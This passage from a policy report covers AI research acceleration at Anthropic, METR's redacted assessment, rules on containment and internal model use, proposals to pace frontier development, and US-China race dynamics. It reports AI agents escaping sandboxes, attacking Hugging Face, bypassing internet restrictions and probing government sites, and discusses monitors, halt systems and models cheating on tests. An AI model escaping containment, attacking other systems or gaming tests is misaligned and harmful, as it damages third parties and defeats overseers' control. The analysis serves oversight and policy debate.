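The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as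 much.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. It is far from clear that it will compound, because the current rate is so uncertain.

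#### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing a faster way to train models would help every rival adopt it. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe the omissions in general terms. But a member of Congress trying to learn whether the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 would have to trust METR's judgment, and METR's own staff did not entirely agree.

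Anthropic's reporting shows why outside access matters. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private report's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a speed-up of more than twofold was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

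The public statement was therefore defensible but misleading. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. It also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models at that time was low.

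METR (2026) reached a similarly mixed verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the company's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". A company can be right about its risks and still give regulators poor evidence, which would be a bad practice to continue with more dangerous models.

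#### Why acceleration matters before release

Someone who favors rules on use could accept METR's estimate and still question whether faster research is harmful. It might bring useful products sooner, and officials could check each model before it went on sale.

If AI development speeds up, officials would learn less from a release check about what a company is doing. If models improve at twice the earlier rate, a developer's internal models advance as far during a three-month review as they once did in six months. By the time officials approve a model, its developer may be using a much stronger one to design the next. If that stronger model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, it could affect the research behind several later models before any of them reaches a release check.

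Released models also show only part of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, well within the margin of error, but makes a single jump hard to believe. Congress might not need to do much about a single jump, but a continuing acceleration would keep shortening the time it has to respond.

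Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern. In late 2025 they published an article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be bad and that governments should watch for one. A government couldn't watch for one if it only examined products.

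### Models that companies keep for themselves

Any developer has a stronger model in the laboratory than on the market for a while, because testing and preparing a release take time. By late 2026 the gap seemed to have become more worrying. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company could do much more than its customers even with the same model.

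A strict release rule could widen the gap. Suppose a developer finishes a model that it expects to replace in eight months, and approval takes six. The developer would have about two months to sell the model before it was out of date, and officials might not approve it at all. But the model could help with research immediately. The developer might keep it for internal use and sell a smaller model, trained partly on its outputs, that is more likely to be approved. More capable models help more with research and may be harder to get approved, so the rule would give developers the most reason to hold back the models that Congress most wants to examine.

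The company might also use an unreleased model to write software or design a drug, then sell the result without giving customers access to the model. This probably wouldn't count as deployment under a law that defines it as making a model available to a third party.

Commercial pressure limits how much developers would hold back. They need sales to pay for their next training runs, and a company that released nothing would lose customers to its rivals. Developers seem more likely to release models late or in weaker versions than to stop releasing them. Officials would still be checking a model well behind the one the developer was using for research.

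Whether a model is safer inside the company depends on the kind of danger. A few thousand employees are less likely to include a would-be terrorist than millions of customers are. But the July agents ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers get, and outsiders can't look for faults in a model they have no access to. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

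### Rules on containment and internal use

A middle position is to regulate how developers contain and use their models internally, without limiting how much they train. Several of the bills in Congress already cover some internal use, and Kelley reported the attempt to add containment to the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI says it now takes a similar approach. Its November account lists sandboxes for models in research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protections against misuse for external deployment.

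Citing the July incident, OpenAI also proposes that governments legally require developers, and companies that host or use models, to secure the systems they control. The proposal is sensible, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the burden with its rivals after an embarrassing accident. A developer that spends months on containment loses time to one that doesn't, and a common rule would reduce that disadvantage.

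#### Would it have prevented the July attack?

A rule that only required sandboxes and monitoring might have changed little, because OpenAI already had both. The monitoring tool worked on June 27, but the staff who received the alert let the evaluation continue. A useful rule would have to specify which alerts require a halt, or give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for finishing the test. Either would cause some unnecessary stops. Losing a day of evaluation to a false alarm is much less harmful than an attack on another company, but frequent false alarms would tempt staff to ignore alerts.

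The rule could also require developers to use their production monitoring during internal tests. If OpenAI is right about its guardrails, this might have exposed the attack early with little extra work, since the company had already built them. A hacking test has to allow some dangerous actions, but developers could monitor the agents and stop only those that leave the test environment.

The law could give investigators access after an incident, rather than leaving the company to control it, as OpenAI did in July. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to a deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. One LessWrong commenter suggested giving investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. Such an investigation would be expensive. Another commenter noted that METR had used about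 $400,000 of AI processing, paid for by OpenAI, to study roughly one week of activity.

#### Which objections remain

Rules like these would address much of the complaint that release checks come too late. They would apply even to models that developers never release, and would give officials information about them. They would also preserve most of what supporters of use-based regulation want to protect. A compute threshold would exempt small research projects, and officials wouldn't have to define superintelligence or decide how large a training run should be.

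Officials would still need a standard set by someone other than the developer. ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it. Writing such a standard will be difficult because, as Khan points out, there are no agreed methods for measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. Officials could begin with simpler requirements, such as whether an agent can reach the internet from its sandbox, but a model that passed those tests this year might get around them next year.

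Congress would also find it difficult to regulate containment without affecting training. A model already attempts tasks during reinforcement learning and can try to cheat, so a containment rule that covered only finished models would miss much of the danger. OpenAI hopes that the documentation it wants for these runs will eventually amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but it acknowledges that AI developers can't yet match the rigor of those industries. A law that demanded that rigor now could stop frontier training altogether, while a weaker standard would let training continue with less assurance that the model was contained.

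Finally, these rules would not address acceleration itself. Even if every agent at Anthropic stayed in its sandbox, every monitor worked, and the company reported all its internal use to the government on time, its models could still be improving at least twice as fast as before. Officials would know more about this than METR could tell the public in November, but they would have no power to slow it down.

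## Would slower development make AI safer?

Slower development would probably make AI safer if developers had enough extra time and spent it on safety work. Nobody knows how much time is enough. Anthropic's chief executive thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while some of his critics think many years are necessary. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose delays ranging from eleven days to at least six weeks. A developer could repair a faulty test environment in that time, but the delays are much too short to settle how much time safety work needs.

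### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on September 12. He argues that AI models' abilities are growing faster than developers can learn to control the models, so companies should slow that growth until safety work catches up.

Amodei gives two reasons for reaching this view in 2026. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Amodei thinks that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

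Amodei distinguishes pacing from a halt. Companies would keep training models, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** People from outside groups such as METR would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models.
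2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

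Embedded evaluators wouldn't slow development by themselves, but they could check whether companies are keeping promises to slow down. A company has little reason to keep its promise if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, asks Congress for a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and that directly limits the pace of development. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible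 and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

Anthropic announced several voluntary measures at the same time. It will wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help research improvements to later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that this period could grow. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest. It is also delaying the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people who had been making the models more capable, are moving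 to alignment, security and safeguards.

### Who agreed, and who objected

At a staff meeting shortly before Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that after the essay appeared, Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised access for outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company rents data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right".

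By late November, Altman wanted to limit how far AI advances as well as how fast. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits that would change over time on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they also asked for shared safety standards that would apply as models became more powerful.

In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called September's agreement among the major companies rare, but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. For example, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. A company that benefits from the practice Amodei wants to slow has a strong reason to continue it.

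The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sympathetic to Amodei's aim. He accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves, especially when the leading company proposed it.

### What half speed would buy

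METR's measurements give a rough idea of how much difference a slower pace would make. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated the "time horizon" of public models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The best models reached about 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

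If that trend held for a year, the time horizon would double about 3.3 times, to about 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At half the speed, it would reach about 86 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

A limit that kept development at half speed for one year would gain only six months. If the old rate then resumed, models would take another six months to get from 86 hours to 272, so they would reach 272 hours after 18 months instead of 12. To gain the extra year or two that Amodei has in mind, companies would have to keep to half speed for two to four years.

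These figures are only an illustration, because the trend may not hold and a model that can do seven weeks of programming isn't necessarily three times as dangerous as one that can do two. The measure also works best for tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on this limitation. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

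That result is also relevant to whether the extra time would help. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, and it depends heavily on judgment. If AI speeds up coding much more than this kind of work, fast development leaves safety researchers further behind with each new model, and slower development would let them catch up. But one failed exercise isn't enough to show that this gap exists across safety research, and models may soon get better at designing evaluations.

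The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers must make each generation of AI safe enough before they build the next one, and that this takes time even if AI systems do most of the alignment work. If they do, how much a slower pace helps would depend on what the AI systems work on in the extra months, and a company that spent those months on a more attractive product would gain very little safety.

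### How much time is enough?

Amodei and his critics disagree most about how difficult it is to make very capable AI safe. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would take many years of slower development. The group doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. It favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement.

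Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good safeguards solve most problems with current AI systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he thinks Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much more powerful systems. Amodei hopes Anthropic will pull its rivals toward better safety practices by staying near the front. Mowshowitz replies that staying near the front also pulls them toward superintelligence.

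The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of Anthropic's measures. A 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if developers kept to it throughout the rapid improvement the group expects. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this figure is slightly too low.

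In these estimates, a two-week waiting period achieves more than a six-week postponement because it applies again to every new model, so it keeps delaying the point at which each model can help build its successor. The postponement happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. All these figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. But the ordering makes sense, and it suggests that Congress should pay more attention to what a limit slows than to how long it lasts.

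Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day delay is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so a 14-day delay for each would add up to 84 days. Those twelve weeks would make little difference if alignment needs years of further work, but they could be quite valuable if the remaining problems are mostly untested safeguards and poor security.

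### The cost of delayed benefits

The most obvious objection to slowing AI is that it would also delay the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even a one-year delay could mean that many people die waiting for treatments.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose new AI would save two million lives a year, and badly controlled AI could cause a disaster that kills a billion people. A limit that delays the new AI by one year would mean two million more deaths, so it breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would lower it by five points should want the delay, while someone who expects the research to achieve almost nothing should oppose it, even if they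 consider the disaster quite likely.

The loss might be smaller because a limit on frontier models would leave existing models on sale. Hospitals and drug companies could keep finding uses for those, and most organizations are still learning to use the models they already have. But a limit would matter a lot if the most valuable medical research needed abilities that only the next generation of models had.

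Supporters also argue that going slower now might bring society the benefits of AI sooner, because a serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI much more harshly than a waiting period would. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) summarizes the argument as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". American nuclear power is a partial precedent. Regulators approved no new reactor construction for more than thirty years after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although high costs had already damaged the industry.

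### A jump when the limit ends

A limit might also delay progress and then lead to a sudden jump. If Congress capped the size of training runs for a year, factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding better training methods through smaller experiments. When the cap ended, companies could use all the new chips and methods at once.

In the worst case, models in the example based on METR's figures might jump from 86 hours to 272 within weeks. They would then reach 272 hours on about the same date as without a limit, so the limit would have gained no time. It would also have done more harm than good, because society would have missed the chance to learn from models at 120 or 200 hours.

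How large the jump would be depends partly on how much methods can improve without more computing power. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) discusses an assessment of Anthropic, where the speed-up was not held back by a shortage of computing power. This counts against the view that experiments are a severe bottleneck. But Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, and that some methods may only emerge when companies train at a larger scale. If he is right, a cap would hold back methods as well as models, and the jump when it ended would be smaller.

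Congress could reduce the problem by raising a cap in steps. It could also limit the use of new models in AI research, which would slow the accumulation of new methods. A separate waiting period for each model does this, and the periods end at different times. The objection is therefore much stronger against a short halt in training than against a lasting limit on how companies use AI to build AI.

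### The 2023 letter and what researchers need to study

Amodei argues that safety researchers need models to study, so they may learn little from a pause that comes too early. He makes this argument about the best-known proposal for a pause, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Musk was among the signers.

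None of the leading developers agreed to stop. Google said in May 2023 that it was training its first Gemini model, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The main US government response came that October, when President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Several bills in Congress now use the same threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

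Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong.

He is probably right that six months of laboratory work in 2023 would have taught researchers little about agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But some preparation can be done without advanced models. The 2023 letter also called for shared safety protocols and stronger oversight, and a well-staffed testing agency founded that year would have been very useful in the summer of 2026.

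The same objection could apply again if a future halt lasted long enough, because researchers might learn most of what they could from the current models and need stronger ones to discover the next set of problems. A waiting period largely avoids this. Anthropic's version bars a new model only from research that aims to make future models more capable, so safety researchers can use it from the first day. The company has to decide which research has that aim, which isn't always obvious. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

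### An advantage for the companies already ahead

Palihapitiya's complaint has some merit. A limit on growth that applied equally to all companies would tend to preserve their current ranking. If a smaller developer is catching up with Anthropic and both have to halve their rate of improvement, the smaller one will take twice as long to close the gap. Evaluators and risk assessments also cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, unless the law exempts small companies.

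But some limits would affect the leaders more. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a company several months behind could use its new model for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait. Anthropic has also accepted delays that its competitors haven't promised to match. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

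It is hard to tell how much the delay has cost Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that the company had raised $81 billion by going public eleven days earlier. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

Karpf's main point is that someone other than Anthropic should set the limit, because Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show that slower development would be less safe. An independent agency could decide which companies must wait and for how long, although the leading companies would certainly lobby it.

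### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI has paused some of its frontier training twice, which gives a little evidence of how a developer uses a pause. The table compares those pauses with Anthropic's postponement.

| Delay | What stopped | Length | What the company did with the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release | Two weeks | Strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
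| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Rebuilt containment so that frontier training runs offline |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for its next generation of models | At least six weeks | Plans to improve protection of the weights and alignment |

The September pause followed another containment failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and reached a public chatbot service. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that OpenAI's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

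OpenAI then made substantial changes. Its October account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes offline training and evaluation environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI also used its strongest models to search for ways out, and they found weaknesses, including new paths to the internet. According to OpenAI's later statement on managing frontier risk, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

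The two pauses show that a company can stop and restart frontier training and use a short break to fix a specific problem. But a break may not be enough. OpenAI strengthened its research environments in August, and a model still got out about a month after the company disclosed that work. Either two weeks was too short or the staff worked on the wrong weaknesses.

Congress can't learn much from the pauses about an industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI stopped for eleven days in September, about a tenth of METR's doubling time, and on that trend the time horizon would grow by only about 7% in that period. Other companies were free to keep training, so the pauses didn't test whether rivals would honor a common limit, or whether progress would jump once a long limit ended. OpenAI may also have given up little by pausing. Siddiqui reports that by September 11 the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and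 was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

Both pauses also dealt mainly with containment. Stronger isolation makes it harder for a model to attack other computers, but it doesn't change whether the model would try. OpenAI's separate hold on its largest reinforcement learning run in August was closer to what Amodei proposes, because it depended on evidence of alignment.

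## Would American limits hand the lead to China?

A short American limit on the pace of AI development probably wouldn't hand China the lead, because the best Chinese models appear to be several months behind. A limit lasting years could, unless China slowed down too. Export controls might lengthen the American lead, and an agreement with inspections could let both countries slow down together. But President Trump and President Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026 without announcing a limit for either country.

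### The race argument

Trump describes AI as a race with one winner. In September he told the United Nations that "we're leading now over China by a lot", according to Roll Call. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument is more defensive. He thinks American laboratories need to stay ahead because that is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

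The full argument is that the first country with highly capable AI could use it to speed up its research, grow its economy and strengthen its armed forces, so its lead would grow. A law that held back OpenAI but not its Chinese rivals would help China build such AI first.

The risk of losing the lead to China is a good reason to oppose a limit only if the limit would use up the American lead, China would keep going at full speed, and the lead is worth the extra risk of hurrying. The lead would also have to last. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years. AI that helps improve itself might preserve a lead for longer, but a thief who copied the model weights could end it much sooner.

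### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The estimate is almost a year old and excludes unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far ahead of their public ones, so the American lead may be larger, though Chinese developers could have unreleased models too.

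A seven-month gap is also a larger gap in capability when models improve faster. On METR's trend, time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a country seven months behind has models that can handle tasks only about a quarter as long. If the best American model can handle 27-hour tasks, the best Chinese one would handle tasks of about seven hours.

If the United States had a seven-month lead and slowed to half speed while China kept its pace, China would catch up in 14 months. If the United States stopped completely, China would catch up in seven. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants would use up much less of the lead, since the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Trump's claim that America leads "by a lot" therefore weakens the case against a short limit.

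These calculations probably overstate how quickly China would catch up. Chinese developers can learn from American products and research, and American companies have accused some Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. If American developers slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy, and overtaking the Americans would be harder than following them.

### Would China slow down too?

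China already regulates the release of AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States does. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Some of these questions concern discrimination or privacy, but many are about politics, so passing the test doesn't show that a model is safe in the sense Congress is debating.

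The Interim Measures exempt research and development that doesn't provide services to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a much more capable model and use it internally without going through this assessment. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but it is nonbinding guidance. None of these documents limits the pace of development.

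Xi has at least expressed interest in cooperation. At a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, he called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from China's state news agency. Such a statement commits him to very little. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A Chinese official who believed that would have much the same reason to keep racing as Trump has.

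### When racing is the rational choice

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two countries can end up racing even though each would prefer that both slow down. Without a disaster, each country gets 10 points if both race or both slow down. A country that races alone gets 14 and leaves the other with 4. If one or both race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

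The table lists the average result for the United States first, then for China. For example, a country that races alone gets 90% of 14, or 12.6.

| 10% risk of disaster | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 10, 10 | 3.6, 12.6 |
| **US races** | 12.6, 3.6 | 9, 9 |

The United States does better by racing whether China slows (12.6 instead of 10) or races (9 instead of 3.6). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 9, although they would each get 10 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

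Now suppose that racing carries a 50% chance of disaster.

| 50% risk of disaster | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
| **US races** | 7, 2 | 5, 5 |

Each country should now do what it expects its rival to do. Slowing down is better if the rival slows down (10 versus 7), and racing is still better if the rival races (5 versus 2). Both countries slowing down and both racing are stable outcomes, so the result depends on whether the countries trust each other, which makes inspections much more valuable.

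With these payoffs, the change happens when the risk passes about 29%. If a disaster scored −30 points instead of zero, it would happen at about 9%. People who agree about China can therefore still disagree about racing, because they differ on how likely a disaster is or how bad it would be. The game assumes that a second racer adds no risk. If a second racer adds enough risk, slowing down can be the better choice even when the other country races.

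Officials don't know which table describes their situation. Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, would presumably put the risk well below 10%. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". That position makes most sense if the risk is so high that an American victory would be worth little.

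### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Countries can also choose how cautiously to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice as a competition between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. If a team with a safety level of 0.8 wins, there is an 80% chance that its AI is safe and a 20% chance of disaster.

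Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins. Its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ:

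*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

The leader can add precautions until the second team would rather cut its own and overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win only by dropping to just below *s* − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two values are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so a more careful leader would lose.

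Suppose enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.1, which the second team could erase by giving up 10 percentage points of safety, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.4 the chance is 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader can be completely safe and still win. Lowering enmity would also help. If it fell to 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.1 could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5.

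Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two tend to be closer together. More surprisingly, information about capabilities does too. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because teams that learn they are nearly level take big risks. Governments that exchanged test scores without checking each other's precautions might therefore make the race more dangerous.

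The model leaves out a lot by assuming that there is a single winner, that all the danger comes from the winner's AI, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company that had not won the race, and better monitoring can make a product easier to sell. The model also assumes that teams can't make binding agreements, which is the main thing a government could change.

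American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, so they may be closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. If so, the model suggests that much of the pressure to cut corners comes from competition within the United States. Congress could relieve that pressure without China's help, as long as the limit delays American companies by less than their lead over China.

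### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington for three days in late September 2026. Both governments then announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

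If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could still use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident. But the channel would not slow AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

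Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterward, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But Trump said in Shenzhen on November 19 that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The cooperation so far covers accidents, testing and weapons, and doesn't restrict which models either country can train. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

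### Slowing China with export controls

Members of Congress who won't limit American developers may still vote to limit Chinese ones. In July, Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version of the annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can now buy under license.

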